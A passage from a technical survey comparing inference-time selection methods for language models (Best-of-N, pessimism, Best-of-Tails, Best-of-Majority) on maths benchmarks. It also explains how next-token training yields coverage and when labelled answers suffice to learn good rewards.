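| GSM8K, Best-of-N | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +4.10 ± 1.08 | +12.12 ± 0.95 | +13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.71 ± 4.76 | +14.29 ± 5.24 | +24.48 ± 5.55 | +21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MMLU, Best-of-N | −5.61 ± 5.50 | +7.57 ± 6.05 | +25.41 ± 6.10 | +16.20 ± 6.42 |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.41 ± 3.84 | +18.36 ± 4.02 | +41.47 ± 4.30 | +26.72 ± 3.98 |
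| MATH, Best-of-N | +3.32 ± 3.98 | +15.36 ± 4.27 | +41.74 ± 4.35 | +21.72 ± 4.19 |

Pessimism clearly beats Best-of-N on GSM8K with OASST. The two methods are practically tied on all three tasks with Llama-RM, and Best-of-N is slightly ahead on GSM8K with ArmoRM.

The four base models give 44 such comparisons. Pessimism is ahead in 28, Best-of-N is ahead in 15, and one is an exact tie. Which method is ahead tends to vary with the reward model.

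| Reward model | Pessimism ahead | Best-of-N ahead | Best-of-N worse than the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 of 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Gemma-RM | 10 of 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-RM | 4 of 11 | 7 | 0 |
| ArmoRM | 4 of 11 | 7 | 0 |

This roughly matches the theory. Limiting how far a method can favour high-scoring answers helps most when the scores are unreliable, but it lowers accuracy somewhat when they are reliable.

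Most of the differences are small, though, and the error bars overlap in all but six of the 44 comparisons. Five of those six favour pessimism, all with OASST. The largest difference is for Mistral-7B on MATH, where pessimism gained 10.3% and Best-of-N lost 20.1%. The sixth favours Best-of-N, which gained 63.7% with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM on GSM8K, while pessimism gained 53.2%.

Overlapping error bars don't prove that two methods are equally good. The standard errors here reflect how much results vary from question to question. Both methods were tested on the same questions, so comparing their results on each question could have revealed smaller differences.

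### A tuned method against an untuned one

The design of this comparison favours pessimism. Huang and colleagues report pessimism's accuracy at the best β, and they describe no separate set of questions for choosing that β. They fixed N at 8,192 for Best-of-N, although in theory a large N is what makes it fail.

Best-of-N with N = 1 is a random draw from the base model, so its change in accuracy is zero by definition. A tuned Best-of-N would therefore have shown no change at worst, rather than a loss of 5.61%, while pessimism gained 0.87% ± 0.94. The headline result for Phi-3-Mini with OASST therefore shows that pessimism avoids the harm of drawing too many samples, not that it gains much from a weak reward model. The same is true for Phi-3-Small, where pessimism gained 0.25% ± 0.88. Pessimism did gain accuracy from OASST on GSM8K with Mistral-7B (4.15%) and Llama-3-3B (5.20%), but the relevant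 comparison is again with Best-of-N at its best N.

Huang and colleagues themselves write that pessimism and a properly tuned Best-of-N perform similarly. Sriraman and Block write that a well-tuned Best-of-N has mostly done better than pessimism in practice.

Performance at a large N matters because practitioners often don't know the best N, but they don't know the best β either. A more even comparison would choose N for one method and β for the other on the same practice questions, then test both methods on new ones.

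The result for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM also suggests that the search for the best β was incomplete. As β approaches zero, pessimism puts all its weight on the top-scoring answer in the batch. If the sampler rejects that answer, the implementation falls back on Best-of-N, which returns the same answer. A small enough β would therefore have matched Best-of-N's 63.7%. The best reported result was 53.2%, so either the values of β tested did not go low enough or nobody tuned β for this pairing.

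At small values of β, the accuracy of pessimism dipped slightly for some values of N. Huang and colleagues attribute this to runs in which N was small compared with 1/β, so that the sampler often accepted no response and the method fell back to Best-of-N.

The number of answers the sampler examined before accepting one also fell as β rose, as the theory predicts. This did not reduce the method's total computation in the experiment, because the method had already used all 8,192 answers to estimate the threshold λ.

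### Tasks where the theory predicts little difference

Huang and colleagues suspect that the two methods were so close because of the tasks, since a tuned Best-of-N is already nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

This explains why a tuned Best-of-N would do well, but the tables report Best-of-N at N = 8,192. In the running example, with C_∞ = 16, the tuned N was 74. At 8,192 draws the overrating term, √(N · ε_RM²), is 0.91 even for a reward model with an error of 0.01, so the theory guarantees almost nothing. Yet with Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ArmoRM, Best-of-N beat the base model in all 33 comparisons. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the most harmful errors a reward model could make, but they show that the errors of these three models were much less harmful.

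Huang and colleagues also ran a small test on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, with Gemma-2-2B as the base model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each selected answer was better than one of the base model's answers. With so few prompts and only five repeats, the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

Even a larger version of this test might have found no difference. It measures the win rate against the base policy, and Sriraman and Block found that a tuned Best-of-N is nearly optimal for that objective. Pessimism should have the clearest advantage when rewards take many values and the comparator makes a few answers vastly more likely than the base policy does. Huang and colleagues suggest that grading whole proofs, instead of only final answers, would come closer to these conditions.

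### A second group's test of pessimism

Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails, their rule that adapts to how many answers score near the maximum, with InferenceTimePessimism, Best-of-N and soft Best-of-N. They used the same three benchmarks and four reward models as the earlier experiments, with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B as base models. They stored 4,096 answers per question, varied N from 1 to 1,024 and averaged the results over ten trials.

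They also ran an open-ended test on 805 everyday assistant requests from AlpacaFarm. The base model was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, and they stored 12,600 answers per prompt. This test is closer to the conditions in which the theory favours pessimism, since it measures an average numerical reward on long, varied answers. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, though, the "true" reward came from a reward model, in this case Alpaca-RM, which has seven billion parameters and was trained on human preferences.

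Hsu and colleagues present the outcomes as plots. In many of them, Best-of-N and soft Best-of-N improve at first and then lose true reward while their scores keep rising. Pessimism does not decline, but it stops improving early. Best-of-Tails often reaches a higher true reward than pessimism without the later fall. The size of its advantage depends on the pairing:

- With Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, it beats all the baselines.
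- With Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, it only matches Best-of-N.
- With Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K, it ends up close to pessimism.

The AlpacaFarm plot with Llama-RM as the reward model shows the same general pattern as the maths tasks.

The early levelling-off of pessimism may be weak evidence about the method of Huang and colleagues, because the formula Hsu and colleagues give for the method omits the threshold λ. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, linear weights without a threshold can raise the average score from 0.50 to at most 0.67, however many answers the method draws. The original rule with β = 0.02 would raise it to 0.93. If the experiments used the formula as written, pessimism had to stop improving early.

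The decline of soft Best-of-N is also hard to interpret, because the temperature may simply have been too low for a large N. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, can tune this temperature, but Hsu and colleagues did not use it as a baseline.

Best-of-Tails was also tuned. On the maths and multiple-choice tasks, Hsu and colleagues set its reference value κ₀ to the median tail index of the test prompts. Computing this median requires no correct answers, but a deployed system would have to estimate it from earlier prompts.

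### Filtering out rare answers

Di and colleagues used somewhat newer base models, Qwen3-4B (from 2025) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to test Best-of-Majority, which discards rare answers before ranking the rest by score. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which specialises in maths. The tasks were GSM8K, 500 MATH problems, and problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Each method could submit between one and ten answers and got credit if any of them was correct. They compared Best-of-Majority with majority voting and Best-of-N, but not with InferenceTimePessimism.

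With Qwen3-4B, Best-of-Majority beat both baselines on the MATH problems at every number of submissions. On GSM8K and AIME, it beat Best-of-N with few submissions and roughly matched it with more. The narrowing gap makes sense, since a method that can submit ten different answers depends much less on ranking the right one first. With the smaller Qwen model, Best-of-Majority beat Best-of-N on MATH and AIME but only matched it on GSM8K.

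Di and colleagues then varied the number of samples, N, from 100 to 2,000 on AIME with Qwen3-4B, allowing one, three or five submissions. The accuracy of Best-of-N tended to fall as N grew. Best-of-Majority was much steadier and beat both baselines from 200 samples onwards. Majority voting stayed well behind and gained little from more samples.

Di and colleagues used an unusual version of Best-of-N in this experiment, however, giving each group of solutions with equivalent final answers the average score of its members. Suppose the solutions that reach the correct answer average 0.80, with a best score of 0.95, while a single wrong solution scores 0.90. Ordinary Best-of-N returns the correct answer, but ranking by group averages returns the wrong one. Larger batches contain more of these isolated, high-scoring wrong solutions, so the averaging may account for part of the decline.

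The experiment also falls outside the conditions of the theorem for Best-of-Majority. In most runs, the filter kept answers that made up at least about 0.5% of the draws, or roughly three appearances among 500. In the theorem, this cutoff corresponds to a coverage coefficient of 150. With a reward-model error of 0.01 and one submission, the theorem would then require about 34,000 draws. The largest run used 2,000, so the filter evidently helps with far fewer draws than the guarantee requires.

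### Shapes and rates

In all three sets of experiments, Best-of-N's performance declined in at least some settings, and the performance of rules that limit how much it relies on rare answers declined less or not at all. Earlier work had found the same decline with other models. These results are good evidence that the mechanism in the theory operates in real language models, but the three papers used only small base models, with seven billion parameters or fewer.

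The most detailed measurement of the decline is still the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. In their formula, the term that causes the decline is proportional to the KL divergence, and it grows much more slowly than the worst-case bound of √N. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, this term grows by a factor of 1.7, while √N grows by a factor of 7.7. Their curve does not refute the bound, which describes the worst case, but it does show that the bound is not a reliable way to predict how quickly performance will fall in practice.

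Benchmark averages make the rates even harder to see. The best N differs between prompts, so as N grows, accuracy can rise on half of the questions and fall on the other half while the average stays flat. Plotting accuracy for each question would avoid this, and these groups generated enough answers to do it.

A direct test of the rates would also need reward models whose errors differ by known amounts. If an experimenter could cut ε_RM by a factor of eight and keep everything else fixed, then, ignoring logarithms, the worst-case regret of a tuned Best-of-N should fall by a factor of four and that of pessimism by a factor of eight. This difference disappears on right-or-wrong tasks, so the maths benchmarks that dominate these experiments are poorly suited to detecting it.

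## Where do good coverage and an accurate reward model come from, and can either be measured?

The bounds on selection methods take the coverage coefficient C and the reward-model error ε_RM as given, but both come from training. A base policy gets its coverage mostly from the text it learned from, and a reward model gets its accuracy from labelled answers. Chen and colleagues analyse how coverage arises. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* when labelled answers are enough to learn which answers are good.

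### From training data to coverage

Language models learn by next-token prediction, which raises the probability of each token in the training text given the tokens before it. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the training set has n prompts, each with one answer drawn from a data distribution π_D. Training picks the maximum-likelihood model, which is the one in a fixed class that gives the whole set the highest probability. This model becomes the base policy.

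Training of this kind can help only if the data contain good answers. Suppose π_D is right 10% of the time on every prompt, and let the comparator be π_D restricted to its correct answers, which makes each of them ten times as likely. Then

Cov_M of the comparator ≤ 10 × Cov_(M/10) of π_D,

where Cov_M is the share of a distribution's answers that it makes at least M times as likely as the base policy does. A base policy that covers its training data well therefore also covers the task, with a loss of a factor of ten in two places.

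### Why KL divergence looks hopeless

The training loss measures cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence of π_D from the model plus a constant. The formula exp(KL/ε) converts a bound on this divergence into a number of draws, but that number grows exponentially with answer length. If each token adds 0.01 to the divergence, the formula gives e^100 draws for a regret of 0.1 on 1,000-token answers.

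More training data does not remove the dependence on length. Chen and colleagues show that even in a class of models with one adjustable parameter, the KL divergence can be at least H/(4n) with probability at least ¼, where H is the number of tokens in an answer and n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 training examples and 10,000-token answers, this lower bound is 2.5. The formula then gives about 70 billion draws, and doubling the answer length squares that number.

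A few cases that are missing from the training data can cause most of this divergence. In the simplest example, there are two possible answers, and one has probability 0.001 under π_D. A training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of not including this rare answer. If it is missing, the maximum-likelihood model gives it probability zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001 at every M above 1, because the model covers everything except the rare answer.

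With 10,000 examples, the model's probability for the rare answer is at least half the true value about 97% of the time. In that case Cov_M is zero for every M above 2. In general, n examples will almost certainly include the rare answer if its probability is well above 1/n, and missing a less likely answer adds little to Cov_M. So with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_M is at most of order log(1/δ)/n, even though the expected KL divergence is infinite.

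Long answers cause the same problem, because a model that has learned nothing about some type of prompt can be wrong at every token. The contribution of those prompts to the KL divergence therefore grows with answer length, whereas the coverage profile counts each such answer only once, whatever its length.

### The coverage principle

Chen and colleagues use the name "coverage principle" for the tendency of next-token prediction to produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the class of models contains π_D. For M of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

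Cov_M ≲ (1/log M) · min over α of [log K(α)/n + α] + [log K(c · log M) + log(1/δ)]/n,

where c is a small constant. K(α) measures the richness of the class. It is the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class agrees with one of them to within α on the log-probability of every answer.

The first term falls as M grows, and is a third as large at M = 1,000 as at M = 10. The second term accounts for rare cases that the training set may miss, as in the two-answer example. Its count of representatives is very coarse, since two models can share a representative even if they differ by a factor of M^c on every answer.

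The proof relies on how heavily the logarithm penalises an uncovered answer. Suppose a candidate model fails to cover 5% of π_D's answers at M = 1,000, and 50 of 1,000 training examples are such answers. On each of them, the candidate's log-probability is at least 6.9 below that of π_D, for a total deficit of about 345. Since π_D is also in the class, training can choose the candidate only if it makes up this deficit on the other 950 examples. Those examples came from π_D, so the candidate could do this only by luck, with probability below 10^−128. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the answers.

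K(α) can still depend on the answer length H. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the dependence is only logarithmic. For richer models, Chen and colleagues replace H with an effective length, roughly the number of tokens that are hard to predict from the preceding text. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so the effective length may be much smaller than H. But if nearly every token is hard to predict, good coverage can require at least as many training examples as there are tokens in an answer.

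Without the assumption that the class contains π_D, maximum likelihood can choose a model with worse coverage than another model in the class.

### Coverage can get worse during training

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic graph problems, where they knew π_D exactly and could compute both the KL divergence and the coverage profile. A small transformer read a description of a graph and wrote a path from its start to its end.

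In the first experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and a rule determined which one π_D took. The rule had two versions that always gave different paths, one for 90% of the graphs and the other for 10%. The graph determined which version applied, but in a way that was too complicated for the model to learn.

An idealised calculation shows why cross-entropy and coverage conflict in this setup. Suppose the model has learned both candidate paths but not which one is correct.

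| Probability on the common and uncommon versions' paths | Cross-entropy | Success with 1 draw | Success with 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 82% | 94% |

Training moves the model towards the second row, which has the lower cross-entropy but does worse with five draws.

In the experiment, the KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, while coverage improved at first and then worsened. The two measures predicted the success of Best-of-N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

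The second experiment varied the length of the paths. In 5% of the graphs, half of the layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the rule for choosing was again too hard to learn. If the model guesses evenly, these graphs add 0.14 to the KL divergence with 8 intermediate layers and 0.42 with 24, but at most 0.05 to the coverage profile at any length. The measurements followed this pattern, with the final KL divergence growing in proportion to length and coverage staying the same.

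Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to separate cross-entropy from coverage, so the results show that the two can diverge, but not how often they do. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, found a similar conflict in a real language model, OLMo-3 7B. Their fine-tuning method skips the training answers on which the model has already improved most. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, it lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 53.0% to 51.4% but raised the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 74.7% to 78.8%. On OMEGA-500, a maths benchmark, it made almost no difference to either. A trade-off like the one on MBPP+ is worthwhile only if the selector can recognise the extra correct answers.

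### Three ways to improve coverage

Chen and colleagues propose choosing between checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, by a tournament instead of by cross-entropy. The developer compares each checkpoint with every rival and counts the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least M times as much probability. The developer then picks the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest.

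Suppose checkpoint A gives probability 0.9 to 90% of the held-out answers and 0.0001 to the rest, while checkpoint B gives 0.3 to all of them. A has the lower cross-entropy, 1.02 against 1.20. At M = 100, however, A fails to cover 10% of the answers compared with B, and B covers everything A does, so the tournament picks B. If only the held-out answer counts as correct, Best-of-100 with perfect scores succeeds about 90% of the time with A and essentially always with B.

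The tournament's guarantee is looser than this example might suggest. With M = 100, one version bounds the winner's coverage profile at level 1,000 by the best candidate's profile at level 10, plus an error of order 0.1 and another that shrinks as the number of held-out answers grows. In the graph experiment, though, the tournament selected better checkpoints for Best-of-N than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

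Another proposal changes the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent updates the model after each example, and Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage of the trained model can then depend on answer length. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with length and require small steps, which slow learning on other prompts. Dividing the gradient g of each small batch by λ + ‖g‖, where λ is a small constant, removes the explicit dependence on length. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, also rescales gradients, and Chen and colleagues speculate that it may have a similar benefit.

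Their decoding strategy keeps training the model while it generates an answer. After sampling each token, the model takes a small gradient step that makes that token more likely, then samples the next one. The weights return to their original values at the end of the answer. Combined with token-by-token training, this strategy also gives a guarantee with no explicit dependence on length, but updating the weights for every token would take a lot of compute in a large model. The proofs for both this strategy and gradient normalisation cover only a simplified model whose internal features are fixed.

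### What repeated sampling can measure

In general, nobody can compute the KL divergence or the coverage profile of a real language model, because both depend on the unknown probabilities π_D(y | x). Distillation is an exception, because the training answers come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Without those probabilities, a cross-entropy of 120 on held-out answers could come from a perfect model of text with an entropy of 120, or from a model with a KL divergence of 20 on text with an entropy of 100. Cross-entropy therefore gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The tournament avoids the problem by comparing candidate models only with one another.

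A developer with a reliable verifier can instead estimate the success rate. When the comparator is the base policy restricted to its correct answers, C is one divided by this rate, so a prompt that the model solves 4 times in 256 attempts has an estimated C of 64. Researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is also the expected reward of Best-of-k with perfect scores. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimate from n attempts with c successes:

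pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k).

The pass@k estimate is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With 4 successes in 256 attempts, the pass@16 estimate is 23%.

If the verifier checks only the final answer, these estimates describe coverage of final answers, regardless of the reasoning that led to them. Chen and colleagues point out that coverage of final answers is enough for Best-of-N when only the final answer matters. Coverage of complete, correct solutions may be much worse.

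Repeated sampling provides little information about the hardest prompts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that zero successes in 1,024 attempts still allow a success rate of up to about 0.29% at 95% confidence. So C is probably above 340, but there is no upper limit on C from these data. A model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 would produce no success in 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time.

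This makes small changes in coverage hard to interpret. In the same study, reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the number of AIME 2025 questions that a Qwen model solved at least once from 23 to 25 out of 30, but lowered the number for a Gemma model from 20 to 18. A few lucky or unlucky draws could explain changes of this size. Still, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which training for reasoning raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k at larger k. A developer should measure coverage on the model that will generate the answers, since an earlier version may have had better coverage.

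Pass@k also helps predict how a model will respond to reinforcement learning, though not precisely. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that almost never produced the desired behaviour failed to learn it from a reward given only for complete success. But *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports two starting models with nearly equal pass@64, 80.4% and 80.0%, whose benchmark averages after reinforcement learning were 51.9 and 59.2.

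Open-ended tasks usually have no verifier. A developer can count how many of the base policy's draws the reward model scores above some threshold, but this measures how well the policy covers high-scoring answers, which may not be the good ones.

### Measuring the reward model's error

We can estimate ε_RM from a sample of the base policy's answers if their true rewards are available, but the mistakes that matter most for Best-of-N can be too rare to appear in the sample. The reward model in the earlier example has an ε_RM of 0.01 and is wrong on only one answer in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing none of its mistakes, and the estimate would then be zero. Labelling the highest-scoring answers from large batches is a better way to find such mistakes, although it doesn't estimate ε_RM.

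The pairwise error ε_pw can be estimated from comparisons alone, but a small value is just as hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.0001, a developer would need to test the reward model on about 30,000 random pairs and find no mistakes. People disagree with one another far more often than once in 10,000 comparisons, so the developer couldn't tell the reward model's errors from errors in the labels.

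### Learning which answers are good

Hanneke and colleagues give the learner labeled answers instead of a reward model. In this setting, every answer is either good or bad, and the true reward belongs to a known class R of reward functions. The learner receives m training prompts, each with k labeled answers from the base policy. It then gets a new prompt with k fresh answers and must pick a good one.

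Their coverage condition is that the base policy gives a good answer with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. The coverage coefficient C is then at most 1/γ for the comparator that returns only the base policy's good answers. The class R is learnable if, for every γ above zero, every target error rate above zero and every confidence level below 1, there are finite k and m with which the learner meets the target with at least that confidence. The same k and m must work for every true reward in R, every distribution of prompts and every base policy that meets the coverage condition.

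Whether this is possible depends on the alignment dimension of R. The definition uses a list of d pairs of answers, (y_i, y_i′), each pair for some prompt x_i. R shatters the list if, for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, some reward function in R gives 1 to all the winners and 0 to all the losers. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list that R shatters, or infinity if R shatters arbitrarily long lists.

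| What we know about the true reward | Alignment dimension |
|---|---|
| An answer is good if it is short enough, with a different limit for each prompt | 0 |
| Either the rule above holds on all prompts, or an answer is good if it is long enough | 1 |
| Nothing: any set of answers could be the good ones | Infinite |

In the first row, the learner can return the shortest answer in the batch, which works without any labels as long as the batch contains a good answer. But no amount of data reveals the limit for a new prompt. In an example adapted from Hanneke and colleagues, the limit is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 100, and the base policy produces either an answer exactly at the limit or one that is one unit too long. When the batch contains both, selecting with any learned reward model that outputs only 0 or 1, with ties broken at random, picks the wrong answer at least 49.5%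 of the time. Selecting with a score equal to minus the length would always pick the right one. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a real-valued score first and then selecting with it can work in general.

They also show that a cautious rule can fail. The rule accepts an answer only if every reward function that fits the evidence rates it as good. Suppose there are two answers, A and B. A is good on every prompt except possibly one unknown prompt, where B is good instead. On a new prompt, the rule can accept neither answer, even though always choosing A would be right on every prompt but one.

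### When good coverage is not enough

Theorem 1 of Hanneke and colleagues states that R is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. The method that proves this for finite dimensions learns to compare answers instead of estimating their rewards:

1. Take one pair of answers from each training prompt and discard the pairs whose labels are equal.
2. Train a comparator to pick the good answer in the remaining pairs.
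3. On a new prompt, compare every pair of answers and return the one with the most wins.

Suppose the batch has at least one good answer and B bad ones, and the comparator is right about every pair of a good and a bad answer. Each good answer then wins at least B comparisons, while each bad answer can beat only other bad ones and so wins at most B − 1. The method therefore returns a good answer.

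For an error rate of ε, the method needs k to be at least (1/γ) · log(2/ε), which is 60 answers for γ = 1/16 and ε = 0.05. With alignment dimension d, the number of training prompts is of order

(k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 940,000. Hanneke and colleagues do not claim that it is the smallest number possible.

The lower bound shows that good coverage cannot make up for a reward class that is too rich. Suppose R shatters at least 4mk² pairs. Let the base policy be equally likely, over random prompts, to produce any answer in these pairs, and let a coin flip decide which answer in each pair is good. The base policy is then right half the time on every prompt, so C is only 2.

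With m = 1,000 training prompts and k = 60 answers each, the construction uses 14.4 million pairs. The training data include answers from at most 60,000 of them, so there is at least a 75% chance that all 60 answers to a new prompt come from pairs the learner has never seen. In that case, whichever answer it picks is bad with probability ½. Its average error rate is therefore at least 37.5%, compared with 50% for a random draw. If the alignment dimension is infinite, the adversary can find enough pairs for any m and k.

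The earlier regret bounds don't contradict this, because they assume a small ε_RM. Here, the best possible score for an unseen answer is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whichever way the coin landed. So ε_RM is close to 0.5 and √(C · ε_RM²) is about 0.7, too large to guarantee anything useful.

### What remains open for preference data

The theorem requires each answer to be labeled good or bad, and it assumes that the true reward is in R. Such labels are available when a program can check the answers, but for open-ended tasks, developers usually have only comparisons between answers. Hanneke and colleagues conjecture that the alignment dimension also determines what is learnable when each training prompt has only one labeled answer.

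Preferences between answers of graded quality are harder to analyse. One proposed goal is to return an answer that beats a random answer from the base policy with probability at least 1 − ε. It is unclear how to state the coverage condition in this setting, because γ has no obvious meaning when answers aren't simply good or bad. Existing measures such as C and E_M depend on the choice of a comparator, and it is also unclear whether a coverage condition could avoid one.

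If the goal is only to beat a fresh draw from the base policy, a perfect ranking would make a coverage condition unnecessary. When ties are negligible, the best of 19 draws beats a fresh one 95% of the time, however good or bad the base policy is. Learning the ranking from comparisons is the hard part, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open which classes of graded rewards make that possible.
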